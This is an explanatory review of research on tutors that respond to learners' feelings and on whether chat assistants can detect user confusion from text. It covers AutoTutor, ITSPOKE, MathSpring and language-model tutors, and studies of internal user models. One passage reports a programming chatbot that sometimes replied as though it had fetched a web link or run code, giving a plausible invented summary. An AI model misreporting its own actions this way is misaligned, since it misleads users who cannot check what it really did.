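A tutor that explains everything at the first sign of confusion may do the thinking that the student needed to do, though students might like it. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, asked 105 undergraduates to rate from 1 to 6 what would help them when confused. More information scored 5.15, feedback 4.88 and the correct answer 4.82, while taking a break scored 3.64. Expert human tutors also mostly responded to confusion with direct instruction. But in Lehman's experiments, students learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think about the concept.

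According to Lehman, VanLehn and colleagues recommend that a tutor first prompt the student to reason towards an answer, then ask the student to explain it, and supply the solution only if the student cannot find one. The student then does as much of the work as they can and still gets help when they are stuck.

To follow such a sequence well, a tutor has to know how long the confusion has lasted and whether the student is making progress. Weak detectors make duration hard to track. Suppose a detector with 70% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate checks a student every 20 seconds. If its errors were independent, it would flag a student who stayed confused through three checks on all three only 34% of the time. It would flag an unconfused student on all three 3% of the time, so waiting for three flags in a row would prevent most false alarms. Real errors are probably not independent, because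 a student who habitually frowns will look confused at every check.

Progress may be easier to see than confusion. A tutor can check whether each new attempt is closer to the correct answer than the last. If it is, the tutor can probably let the student continue without help. A student who repeats the same mistake probably needs help, regardless of their facial expression.

The right amount of patience also depends on the student. D'Mello and Graesser suggest that productively confusing learners could be a good way to teach difficult concepts, but they do not advocate it for low achievers, students with little motivation or those who might drop out.

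### People who only want the task done

Someone who only wants to finish a task has to deal with the confusion and may get none of the benefit. In the experiments, the benefit was a higher test score, which is no use to a home buyer who only needs to know which figure goes in box 12 of a mortgage form. An assistant that responds with a hint, or asks what the buyer thinks the answer might be, wastes the buyer's time. It should give the answer in words plain enough to avoid confusion.

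Students in Lehman's survey also wanted information and answers, but a student's course is meant for learning, so a tutor has some reason to hold back answers. An assistant has no such reason unless the user gives one. The same buyer might give one an hour later, when deciding whether to sign, by asking to understand how the loan works. The buyer's confusion could look identical both times, so even a perfect confusion detector would not be enough to determine whether the assistant should hold back answers.

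## Do people learn more when a tutor responds to how they feel?

People have not reliably learned more from tutors that respond to their feelings than from the same tutors without those responses. In several small experiments, some kinds of learners benefited, but the kinds differed between experiments. A large classroom trial found no significant difference in test scores or attitudes. In a newer experiment with a language model, helping people correct their own mistakes improved their learning and left them less frustrated, although the tutor had no frustration detector.

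A fair test compares two versions of a tutor that differ only in whether they respond to learners' feelings, and gives both groups of learners the same exam. Few such tests exist. D'Mello and colleagues reviewed six strategies, which they believed covered much of the existing work. Disappointing results are also hard to interpret, because the emotion detector may have misidentified what the learner felt, or the response may not have helped even when the detector was right.

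### Sympathy from AutoTutor

AutoTutor, a conversational tutor, asks hard questions, such as how a computer loads its operating system at startup, and helps the learner build an answer. *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser, 2011) describes a version that also responds to the learner's boredom, confusion and frustration.

This version bases each reply on the emotion it detects, its confidence in that guess, the emotion it detected last time, the learner's general ability and the quality of the latest answer. It first comments on the answer, with a smile and a nod for a good one or a slight frown for a bad one. If the learner seems bored, confused or frustrated, it adds a sympathetic remark in a suitable tone of voice. It then gives the next hint or question.

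The tutor blames the material or itself, never the learner. It might tell a confused learner that it does not always explain things clearly. If a usually strong learner gives a poor answer and seems bored after being frustrated, the tutor might admit that the topic is getting old and offer to help finish it.

The hints and questions did not depend on the learner's emotions, so the experiment tested the effect of adding sympathy and encouragement to the same teaching. Some of the sympathy must have been misplaced, because the detector picked the right state from four options only about half the time.

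In *A Time for Emoting*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 84 learners to the ordinary tutor or the sympathetic one for two 30-minute sessions on different topics in computer literacy. The tests required reasoning rather than recall.

Among learners who scored in the lower half on the pretest, those with the sympathetic tutor learned 0.71 standard deviations more in the second session than those with the ordinary tutor, but no more in the first. They also scored higher on related topics that the tutor had not covered. Learners in the upper half never benefited from the sympathetic tutor, and in the first session they learned less with it than with the ordinary one.

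The researchers concluded that a tutor should wait to offer support until the learner needs it. A beginner who has struggled for half an hour may welcome kindness, while someone who is doing fine may find it irritating. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test a tutor that waited for signs of struggle.

An effect of 0.71 is also surprisingly large. In earlier studies, AutoTutor as a whole improved learning by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so the sympathetic remarks would have added nearly as much as the entire tutor. If the learners were divided evenly, each side of the comparison had only 21 people, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.3. The researchers also made four comparisons, one for each half of the sample in each of two sessions. If sympathy had no effect, the chance that at least one of four independent comparisons would reach significance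 is about 19%.

The result looks weaker for the whole sample. *Towards an Optimal Affect-Sensitive Instructional System of Cognitive Skills* (Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, 2012) reports that the sympathetic tutor was significantly less effective than the ordinary one at first, and slightly but not significantly more effective later. A developer would have had little reason to expect better learning from turning on the sympathy for everyone.

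Learners also rated how closely each tutor resembled a human tutor. According to D'Mello and colleagues, these ratings rose more for the sympathetic tutor and strongly predicted learning. But people may find a tutor more human because they are learning well from it.

### Extra teaching for the inattentive and the unsure

GazeTutor and ITSPOKE changed the teaching as well as the tone. GazeTutor used an eye tracker to detect when a learner had become inattentive. It then told the learner to look at the tutor or at an important picture, and repeated what the learner had probably missed. It responded to inattention rather than to a feeling, but inattention often comes before boredom.

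Each of 48 learners studied four biology topics, some with a tutor that responded to their gaze and some with one that ignored it. The responsive tutor's messages redirected learners' eyes, though less effectively as time went on. Learners scored higher on questions that required deep reasoning when the tutor had responded to their gaze. Their ratings of their own motivation and engagement did not improve, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have missed the benefit.

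Learners with high scholastic aptitude gained much more from GazeTutor's responses than average learners did, and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse. With AutoTutor, the learners who benefited were those who knew least. Both findings could be right, because aptitude differs from prior knowledge, and GazeTutor reminded learners to pay attention while AutoTutor offered sympathy. But developers can't draw a simple rule from them about which learners to help.

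GazeTutor's experiment also had no version that repeated material at random moments. Hearing an explanation twice may help whether or not the listener's mind had wandered.

A 2011 trial of ITSPOKE, the spoken physics tutor, did include a control of this kind. One version of the tutor explained the point further or asked follow-up questions when a learner answered correctly but sounded unsure. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman randomly assigned 72 learners to this version, one that ignored uncertainty, or one that gave the extra teaching at random turns. D'Mello and colleagues report that learners with the responsive version did slightly better than the others, but the difference was not significant.

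In the same trial, learners who received more responses to their uncertainty tended to learn more. This is weak evidence that the responses helped, because the tutor responded to uncertainty only when an answer was correct, so learners who understood more physics had more chances to receive a response. Detection errors also reduced how often the tutor responded.

In 2014, Litman and Forbes-Riley tested responses to disengagement as well. Their 67 participants were college students who had not taken college physics. Each worked through five problems with one of three versions of ITSPOKE and took a 26-question test before and after.

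The first version responded only to whether an answer was right, while the second also responded to disengagement. If a learner gave a correct answer in a bored way, such as "same same same", this version showed a chart of their progress and gave a short tip. If the answer was wrong, it gave a tip and an easy fill-in-the-blank question before explaining the material.

The third version did all this and also responded to uncertainty. If a learner gave a correct but hesitant answer, the tutor confirmed it and then gave the explanation that it would normally give after a wrong answer. The table shows the average normalised gain, with the number of learners in brackets:

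| What the tutor responded to | All learners | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness only | 46.6% (22) | 38.7% (11) | 54.6% (11) |
| Correctness and disengagement | 51.4% (22) | 62.2% (10) | 40.6% (12) |
| Correctness, disengagement and uncertainty | 53.2% (23) | 58.8% (7) | 47.5% (16) |

The overall averages, which give men and women equal weight, rise in the order the researchers predicted, but the differences could easily be chance (p = .62). The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 6.6-point difference between the first and third versions is compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 20. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points would require roughly 175 learners per version.

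The effect of the responses differed significantly between men and women (p = .02). Men learned more when the tutor responded to disengagement, while women showed no reliable difference between versions. Litman and Forbes-Riley had predicted that gender would matter, which makes the result a little more credible. However, one of their earlier experiments found that responding to uncertainty helped only women. The 2014 result is a poor basis for treating men and women differently, because the smallest group had only seven people.

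### What if a person reads the learner's feelings?

Poor detectors could explain some of these weak results. Researchers can test this by replacing the detector with a hidden person, in what they call a Wizard of Oz experiment. In the earlier ITSPOKE experiment that helped only women, a hidden person detected uncertainty, yet only one of the two ways of responding to it improved learning.

A second Wizard of Oz experiment, which Litman and Forbes-Riley also summarise, compared a tutor that responded only to uncertainty with one that also responded to disengagement. Responding to both made highly disengaged learners more motivated, and learners became less uncertain and less likely to stay disengaged. These changes are useful if a developer cares about how a session feels, but they do not show that anyone learned more.

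Whitehill and colleagues tested whether it helps to see the learner more directly. They trained 66 people for about 30 minutes on iPad games meant to improve basic mental skills. They measured improvement with a game in which players looked for sets of three cards whose size, shape and colour were each all the same or all different.

Some learners had a teacher beside them, while others used software controlled by a teacher behind a wall, who decided when to change the difficulty, switch games, give a hint or offer encouragement. Only some of these hidden teachers could watch the learner on live video, so comparing the hidden teachers with and without video isolates the effect of watching the learner.

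Learners improved more when the hidden teacher could see them, but the difference was not significant (p = .09). The researchers took this as tentative support for responding to affect, but said the differences were smaller than they had hoped. The video could also have helped by showing teachers things that have little to do with emotion, such as a learner looking away.

Learners who smiled more in the videos improved less (a correlation of −0.34), and some smiled just after making a mistake. A tutor that treated smiles as a sign of success might have made the game harder for people who were already struggling.

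This was a small pilot study of card games, so it cannot show what would happen in a physics lesson. But it suggests that even a much better detector might bring only a modest improvement in a short session.

### A school year with MathSpring

WestEd, a research organisation, ran a longer and larger trial of MathSpring, the online mathematics tutor. MathSpring gives students problems at their own level, with hints when they need them. Animated characters encourage students to believe that ability grows with effort, to review their progress and to set goals. Teachers receive reports on how their students are doing.

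The trial involved 64 fifth- and sixth-grade teachers in Massachusetts, according to *An Efficacy Study of the MathSpring Personalized Learning System* (2019), a project page that the Institute of Education Sciences, the US agency that funded the trial, later updated with results. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose which teachers would use MathSpring for a full school year. The other teachers taught as usual and could use any other software.

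In 2025, Mingyu Feng and colleagues reported no significant difference between the two groups on the state mathematics exam or on a second mathematics test. The groups also did not differ significantly in their attitudes to mathematics or their approach to learning. The researchers found no sign that MathSpring worked better for students with lower earlier scores or for any demographic group.

This trial deserves more weight than the laboratory studies as evidence about ordinary schools because it was randomised, lasted a school year and used an exam not designed around the tutor. WestEd led the work. Two of MathSpring's developers, Beverly Woolf and Ivon Arroyo, were also investigators, but they had reason to hope for a better result.

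But the trial cannot show whether responding to feelings works, because it compared usual teaching with the whole product, including the encouragement, hints, choice of problems and teacher reports. If the rest of the program was worse than what it replaced, that could have hidden a benefit from responding to frustration. To isolate the effect of responding to feelings, researchers would have to give some classes a version of MathSpring that doesn't do it.

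Students also used MathSpring very little, averaging 190 minutes, or about five minutes a week over a 36-week school year. Half used it for 150 minutes or less, and use ranged from 2 minutes to more than 16 hours.

Classes that used MathSpring heavily did better on the state exam than the control classes, while classes that used it less did about the same as the controls. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much each class used it. A well-organised teacher might find more time for MathSpring and also teach better without it, and the researchers' adjustment for students' earlier scores would not remove that difference.

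Low use may not fully explain the lack of a benefit. AutoTutor's apparent effect emerged within an hour, so three hours might have been enough to produce an effect of that size on the topics students practised. But a state exam covers a whole year's mathematics and could easily miss such an effect. The attitude results are more informative because the characters' messages were about attitudes, and five minutes a week of them did not measurably change how students felt about mathematics.

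### Tutors built on language models

Developers of older tutoring systems had to write most hints and sympathetic remarks in advance. A language model can write them during a session, but early trials have found at most modest effects on learning.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes two of these trials. In one, high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot learned less than students without it. A GPT-4 tutor that gave hints removed this harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook and notes. In the other, Philip Oreopoulos and Nathaniel Low studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in 18 middle schools. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what Khan Academy practice achieves without the AI. Such large trials compare whole tutors, so they do not isolate the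 effect of responding to feelings.

In the Khanmigo trial, students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. A chatbot that responds only when asked will miss many of the people who are stuck.

Asher and colleagues tested a tutor that steps in after every error. They taught 400 adults to turn descriptions of fences into equations. For example, the answer for a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Each adult attempted three such problems and received one of four kinds of feedback, assigned at random.

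The first group saw only the correct answer. The second also saw a general explanation and a diagram. The third saw all of that and, after an error, two or three sentences from a language model about their mistake. In the fourth group, the model withheld the answer and asked guiding questions, then gave the answer if the participant had not found it after six replies.

One participant in the fourth group answered the gate problem with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate would change it. When the participant removed a whole side, the tutor asked whether the gate took up all of that side. The participant then found the right equation.

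| Feedback | Score on practised skills | Practice time (minutes) | Frustration (1 to 6) | Helpfulness of feedback (1 to 6) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| General explanation | 48% | 6.8 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| General and personalised explanation | 42% | 7.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Guiding questions | 54% | 13.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Participants who got guiding questions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the practised skills than those who got either kind of explanation. They also reported less frustration, by 0.39 standard deviations, even though they had worked for nearly twice as long. The researchers had predicted that the questions would bring no extra learning and would make the session feel more draining.

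The learning benefit was only just significant (p = .048) and did not extend to questions beyond the practised skills. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems.

Personalised explanations had no detectable advantage over general ones. Neither kind reliably taught people more than showing them the correct answer, although people rated explanations as more helpful. A developer who relied only on user ratings would probably choose explanations, even though they taught people little or nothing extra.

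Frustration fell even though the tutor had no affect detector. Its task was to withhold the answer and guide participants towards it. Those who corrected more of their errors with its help reported less frustration and scored higher, even after the researchers accounted for how many problems they had solved at the first attempt. Solving the problems may have relieved their frustration, but these participants may also have been closer to understanding the problems from the start.

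The tutor was also brief, conversational and encouraging, which may have helped. The experiment tested the questions, the chance to try again and the friendly tone together.

*Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examines explanation and encouragement separately in conversations between undergraduates on an artificial intelligence course and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. A second language model picked out 1,718 messages in which students were still confused about an earlier reply. The researchers compared features of the tutor's next reply with what the student wrote afterwards.

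When the reply contained an example, comparison or analogy, 21.1% of students showed signs of understanding in their next message, compared with 11.2% otherwise. The odds of understanding were about twice as high (odds ratio 2.08) after adjustment for the reply's length and any encouragement. Replies that acknowledged the student's difficulty or offered encouragement had no detectable link with understanding (adjusted odds ratio 1.03), but the confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.67 means a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

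Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with 20% lower odds that the student understood and 10% higher odds that the student was still confused. Replies averaged 442 words.

These are correlations, and the tutor may have written longer replies to harder questions. Only 90 of the 1,718 replies contained an example, comparison or analogy. The measure of understanding is also generous, because it includes students who changed the subject without showing further confusion, some of whom may have given up. Still, the results don't support the idea that kind words resolve confusion.

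Encouragement may improve how students feel more than how much they learn. Sharmin and colleagues describe a study in which students found feedback with praise, encouragement and emojis more helpful than neutral feedback and felt less angry and demotivated after it, but their work did not necessarily improve. In another study, encouraging language helped students remember material at a shallow level but had no clear advantage over neutral feedback in helping them apply what they had learned.

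Few studies of language-model tutors cover the whole process from modeling the learner's state to measuring the outcome. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies. Only 20 had an explicit model of the learner's state, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Nine studies combined such a model with a response based on it, an explicit teaching strategy and a measured outcome for the learner or the task.

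At most 9 did this for feelings, and probably fewer, because "learner state" in this count also covers knowledge and misconceptions. Adak and colleagues cite work by Borchers and Shou, who found that language-model tutors changed their teaching only a little when they received information about a student's errors or skills. A tutor that correctly identified a student as confused might therefore go on teaching in much the same way.

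### Errors or feelings?

Responding to errors probably produces most of the learning gains that people might credit to responding to feelings, at least in subjects where a tutor can check the answers. People who are stuck tend to make mistakes and feel frustrated, so a tutor that watches for mistakes will often step in at the same moment as one that watches for frustration. ITSPOKE used the same explanation for both. If a learner improves after such an explanation, the improvement may come from the explanation itself, whatever prompted it.

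Adapting to performance has also worked over longer periods. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial in which a language-model tutor adjusted the difficulty of exercises based on how students were doing. Students whose exercises were adjusted did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who worked through a fixed sequence.

But errors only partly show how a learner feels. In the fence experiment, the correlation between frustration and the number of problems people solved on the first attempt was −0.45, so errors accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in frustration. Some of the rest is surely noise, since participants rated their frustration on a single question, but some could be information a tutor might use.

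Whitehill and colleagues give an example of when responding to how a student feels could matter. If a student's performance suddenly drops, the task may be too hard or the student may have stopped trying. The tutor should perhaps make the task easier only in the first case, but may not be able to tell which it is from the wrong answers alone. Students can also be bored while getting everything right.

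Support might also help by keeping people from giving up. Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two at most, and participants in the fence experiment were paid to finish. Asher and colleagues cite evidence that students using educational software often abandon assignments after mistakes. An encouraging remark that persuaded some of them to try again could improve learning over a term. An experiment in which nearly everyone finishes would not show that benefit.

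Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing four versions of a tutor: one that responds to errors, one that responds to feelings, one that does both and one that does neither. This would be fairly cheap with a language model, since the guiding questions in the fence experiment cost about 12 cents per person. But if responding to feelings added 0.1 standard deviations to learning, researchers would need about 1,600 learners with that feature and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

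A general assistant often has no answer from the user to check. When the buyer asks what "amortization" means, the assistant can judge whether its explanation worked only from the buyer's next message.

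## Can a general-purpose assistant tell from text that its user is confused?

An assistant can tell that its user is confused when the user says so. Otherwise the signs are weak, and people who give up usually leave none. Language models guess writers' feelings somewhat better than human readers, but still get many wrong. Models also seem to infer things about their users without anyone building a detector, although researchers have mostly studied traits such as age and income, not confusion.

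### What the next message can show

After reading the explanation of amortization, the buyer might ask what part of it means, rephrase the original question, reply "ok", or write nothing.

When people don't understand each other, they ask for clarification or rephrase their requests, which are both forms of conversational repair. A message like "I don't follow the part about principal" is the best evidence of confusion that text offers, because the buyer has noticed the problem and said where it is. But people don't always admit that they're confused. In the experiments with contradictory characters, learners were reluctant to do so even to a computer.

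A rephrased request is a more ambiguous sign of confusion. The user may not have understood the answer, or may have understood it and seen that it was wrong, incomplete or about something else. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) cites a study of nearly 3,000 interactions with a virtual assistant, in which users sometimes restated a request even though the assistant had apparently understood it.

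A short reply gives the assistant even less information. "Ok" would be more informative from someone who usually writes long messages, but in a new conversation the assistant can't tell how the user usually writes.

A user who stops writing may have found the answer or given up, just as a search without a click can mean either. An assistant that replies only when someone writes to it also can't help a person who has closed the window, even if it guesses correctly that they are confused. Researchers who measure confusion by counting repairs will count users who gave up as having had no trouble, so the most confused users may be missing from the data.

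### Repairs in 84,000 conversations

Wang, Bilal and Zaman published the largest of these studies of repair in September 2026. They analysed ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from July to October 2025 that US users had agreed to share for payment. About 43,100 concerned finance and 41,500 concerned health. They looked for repeated prompts and requests to clarify the assistant's answer.

To find repeats, a program removes common words, punctuation and some word endings from each prompt, then compares the rest with every earlier prompt in the conversation. It calculates three similarity scores for each pair:

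- how closely the two sequences of characters match
- the number of words the prompts share, divided by the number of different words in both together
- the share of the shorter prompt's words that also appear in the longer one, multiplied by 0.85

The program counts a prompt as a repeat if its highest score against the earlier prompts is at least 0.72. Pairs with fewer than two words in common score zero. The researchers chose the threshold after checking possible repeats by hand in a pilot study.

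The rule can flag users who are following well and miss users who are confused. Suppose the buyer asks "What is the fixed rate on this mortgage?" and later "What is the variable rate on this mortgage?" Both questions are sensible, but most of their characters match, so the pair scores a little under 0.8 and counts as a repeat. If the buyer responds to the explanation of amortization with "Explain it like I'm twelve", the new prompt shares no words with the old one and doesn't count as a repeat.

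The researchers trained a classifier to separate clarification requests about the subject ("what does this term mean") from those showing trouble with the assistant's answer ("I don't get your answer"). It scored an F1 of 0.97 on messages held back from training, although the labelled data included synthetic examples, which may be easier to classify than real ones. The analysis counted only trouble with the answer, so it would exclude a buyer who asked what "escrow" means, even though that buyer may well be confused.

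The table shows how the odds of each kind of repair varied with the user's goal. A value of 1 means the odds were the same as in conversations without that goal, and 2 means they were twice as high.

| User's goal | Repeats, finance | Clarifications, finance | Repeats, health | Clarifications, health |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple look-up | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Learning about the subject | 1.80 | 2.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
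| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.22 |
| Creating content | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.06 |

People who wanted to learn about finance were especially likely to need an answer clarified, which makes sense because the material was new to them. But repeats are a poor measure of confusion. In the health data, people creating content had much higher odds of repeating themselves but no detectable increase in clarifications. They may have understood the assistant and wanted another draft.

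Neither the length nor the readability of an answer was a simple guide to difficulty. Readability, which the researchers scored from word and sentence length, had no detectable link with repeats, and easier text even went with slightly more clarifications. Longer answers went with fewer repeats. The odds ratio was 0.997, apparently per word, so 100 extra words would go with about 26% lower odds of a repeat.

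The links also depended on how features of the answer combined, so an assistant couldn't predict repeats or clarifications from the length of its answer alone. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeats, but this link weakened as answers got longer and disappeared at around 600 words. In finance, longer answers went with fewer clarifications when a relatively small share of their words were content words, and with more clarifications when that share was high.

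Longer answers went with fewer repeats, which is surprising because Sharmin and colleagues found that students were less likely to understand longer replies from a tutor. Long answers may settle more questions in advance. People might also be more likely to give up after a long answer, which would look like success in the logs. Or the link could be a statistical artifact, because the models did not adjust for the number of prompts in a conversation, and a long chat made up of short answers has more chances to include a repeat.

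Wang and colleagues describe both measures as signs of difficulty, not direct measures of mental effort, and they did not ask users whether they were confused. Their results show when people repair a conversation, which could happen much more or less often than confusion. The odds of a repeat were about four times as high in Gemini conversations as in ChatGPT conversations, but people chose which product to use, so the difference may be partly due to the users or their tasks.

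### Problems that the user has not noticed

Users don't correct some misunderstandings because they are unaware of them. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) studied "implicit conflicts", in which a user makes a request that doesn't fit an earlier one and gives no sign of having changed the earlier one. In their example, someone asks for a trip for "my wife and kids" that avoids crowded places, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The user may have forgotten about the children or found a babysitter, so the assistant would have to ask.

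An implicit conflict is a mismatch between two of the user's requests, whereas confusion is a state of mind. The person planning the trip may not feel confused, and someone who does can still make requests that are compatible. Conflicts should be easier to find in one respect, because both requests are in the text.

Researchers gave 16 models a set of conversations and asked them to classify the user's latest message in each as normal, an open change of plan or an implicit conflict. The models caught 25% of the implicit conflicts on average, and the best model, Kimi K2.6, caught 53%. They often classified those they missed as normal conversation.

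Models generally did worse when replying than when classifying. Their replies recognised the conflict in 20% of cases on average, and the best model's did in 32%, as judged by another language model. Most of the time they did what the latest message asked. GPT-5.5 was an exception, catching 12% of conflicts when classifying and 30% when replying. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 60 conflicts, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

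These low scores probably reflect a lack of training on this task more than a fixed limit. After training on 2,487 synthetic examples, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, did better on the full benchmark than the much larger Claude Opus 4.8. Newer general-purpose models may also do better without special training.

Users can also be wrong about the assistant itself. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) examined 11,429 conversations about Python programming with a free chatbot that could not browse the web, run code, open files or remember earlier sessions. A language model picked out 754 candidate conversations, and the researchers checked them by hand. In 450 they found a prompt that seemed to assume an ability the chatbot lacked, such as a request to fetch data from a web address.

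That is about 4% of the conversations, but it isn't an estimate of how many users were mistaken. The researchers counted only eight kinds of misconception, which they chose because they were fairly easy to see in a log. In an earlier attempt with 11 kinds, four sets of labels for the same 29 conversations agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). For instance, raters could not settle whether someone who asks if a program "works" believes the chatbot will run it. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that some users may make impossible requests just to see what happens.

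The chatbot's replies often didn't correct the mistake. It refused outright in only a minority of cases, and sometimes it replied as if it had done what the user asked. A person who pastes a link and gets back a plausible but invented summary has no reason to feel confused. The researchers could spot the error only because they knew what the chatbot could do, much as a tutoring system can spot wrong answers because it stores the correct ones.

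### Reading feelings from text

An assistant might instead judge confusion from the tone and wording of a message. The best test is whether its judgement matches what the writer reports. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 US social media users to share their own posts, 729 in total, and choose which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts.

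The readers often disagreed with the writers. Depending on the emotion, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45. The table shows how well each group did, averaged over all the emotions:

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People similar to the writer in age, gender and race | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| People who differed in at least two of these | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

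The models identified more of the emotions that writers reported, but their labels were no more likely to be correct. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made little practical difference. Some errors would be hard for any reader to avoid, because writers often chose "neutral" for posts with obviously emotional language.

Readers did well when the wording was explicit. Li and colleagues found that posts expressing joy might contain the word "happy", and that the posts in which readers recognised confusion contained direct questions. A question may be a useful clue on social media, where most posts are statements, but it is much less useful to an assistant, because people often ask assistants questions without being confused, as when a buyer asks for a due date.

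Emotions are not necessarily easier to read in conversations than in posts. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people took part in simulated customer-service chats and reported their own emotions. Their reports agreed only weakly with outside readers' labels, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 (a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa). Customers sometimes reported annoyance in messages that readers thought were neutral. This may make polite or businesslike customers hard to help.

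A model's emotion labels are hard to interpret without the writer's own report. In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues*, Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal (2025) collected 16,986 conversation turns between 261 undergraduates and PyTutor, a programming tutor built on GPT-4o. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labelled the emotion in each turn, and the researchers combined the labels by vote. Of the student messages, 46% were labelled neutral, 22% confused, 16% curious and 9% frustrated.

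The figure for confusion is about ten times what observers recorded in Physics Playground. Students who ask a tutor for help with broken code may be confused that often, but the models may also have labelled ordinary requests for help as confusion. The researchers had no human labels to compare with, so they could not measure the models' accuracy. A vote among three models would not correct a mistake that all three tend to make.

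Zhang and colleagues also found that negative moods lasted about two turns on average. If so, an assistant would have little time to respond before the mood passed. However, unreliable labels would make moods look shorter than they are, because a single wrong label in the middle of a long one splits it in two.

Together, these studies suggest that a model could detect confusion reasonably well when users express it openly, but poorly when they don't. The studies don't report recall or false-alarm rates for confusion in everyday chats. A developer would need both, along with the base rate of confusion, to calculate how many of an assistant's guesses would be right.

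### Do models form an impression of the user anyway?

The language model inside an assistant may already be estimating things about its user, even if the developer decides that detecting confusion from text is too unreliable to attempt. In one example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style profile. The researchers looked for the individual neurons that carried such inferences. They set up the task to force a guess, so it doesn't show how often a model would make one unprompted.

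*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that the 94 to 98% accuracy of the probes Chen and colleagues trained in 2024 is weak evidence of an internal user model. Simple classifiers trained on the same conversations were right 92 to 98% of the time, using only short sequences of words and letters, with no access to a language model's internal state.

The simple classifiers did so well because the language models that played the users had instructions to make the conversation reflect the trait. This put clues in the wording, some of which were quirks of the model that wrote the text. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90%. Garg concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

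Chen and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. They altered the model's internal state to represent contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and had it answer 30 questions for each trait. GPT-4 then correctly matched the paired answers to their intended users for 93 to 100% of the questions. Word patterns in the conversation can't explain this result, because the question stayed the same. The experiment shows that the model responds to user information that researchers insert, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on such information in ordinary use.

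Later work has moved from invented users towards real conversations, where probes can perform much worse. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied how stereotypes affect what a model infers about its user, and its probes reached 100% accuracy on users' short self-introductions. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on prompts that opened with an explicit clue about the user. These probes had an F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

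Holmov and colleagues therefore tried to capture what a model infers about the user from a natural conversation, using three fairly small models and 13 user attributes. They gave a model a conversation and multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user seemed neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers and fed these, without the conversation, to a second copy of the model. They trained the compression until the second copy's answers were close to the first's.

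The 128 numbers kept nearly all the information about the user that simple probes could find in the full internal state. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing these numbers switched the model's answers about the user in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for similar edits to the full state and 13% for random edits. Editing them could also change ordinary replies, such as which film the model recommended. The edits were not very precise, though, because answers about the other attributes also changed 37% of the time.

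This is better evidence than the original probes that a model's impression of its user can affect what it writes. It doesn't show that the impression is correct, because the researchers trained their system to match the model's impression rather than facts about real users. The models also represented users by default as male, European, middle-income and emotionally neutral. If a model treats people as calm until they show otherwise, it might overlook those who hide their difficulties.

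Confusion was not among the options for emotional state. The closest of the 13 attributes was how simple or sophisticated the user's reasoning seemed, but even an expert can be confused. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude separately represents the other party's emotion, so it's plausible that models represent confusion too, but the finding doesn't show how accurately they do.

Developers may therefore be unable to stop an assistant from modelling its user. Even without a confusion detector, the assistant will probably answer the buyer who writes "sorry, I'm hopeless with money, what is principal?" differently from a banker who asks for the legal definition, because it can pick up the difference from their wording. Telling it never to mention its impression of the buyer might not help. Holmov and colleagues argue that the impression could keep shaping the replies while becoming harder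 to inspect. The developer still has to decide what to do about responses, record-keeping and training.

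## When is it worth acting on a guess that the user is confused?

An assistant should act on a guess that the user is confused when doing so is likely to help confused users more than it burdens everyone else. Because many of its guesses will be wrong, it should mostly choose responses that demand little of users and that they can ignore.

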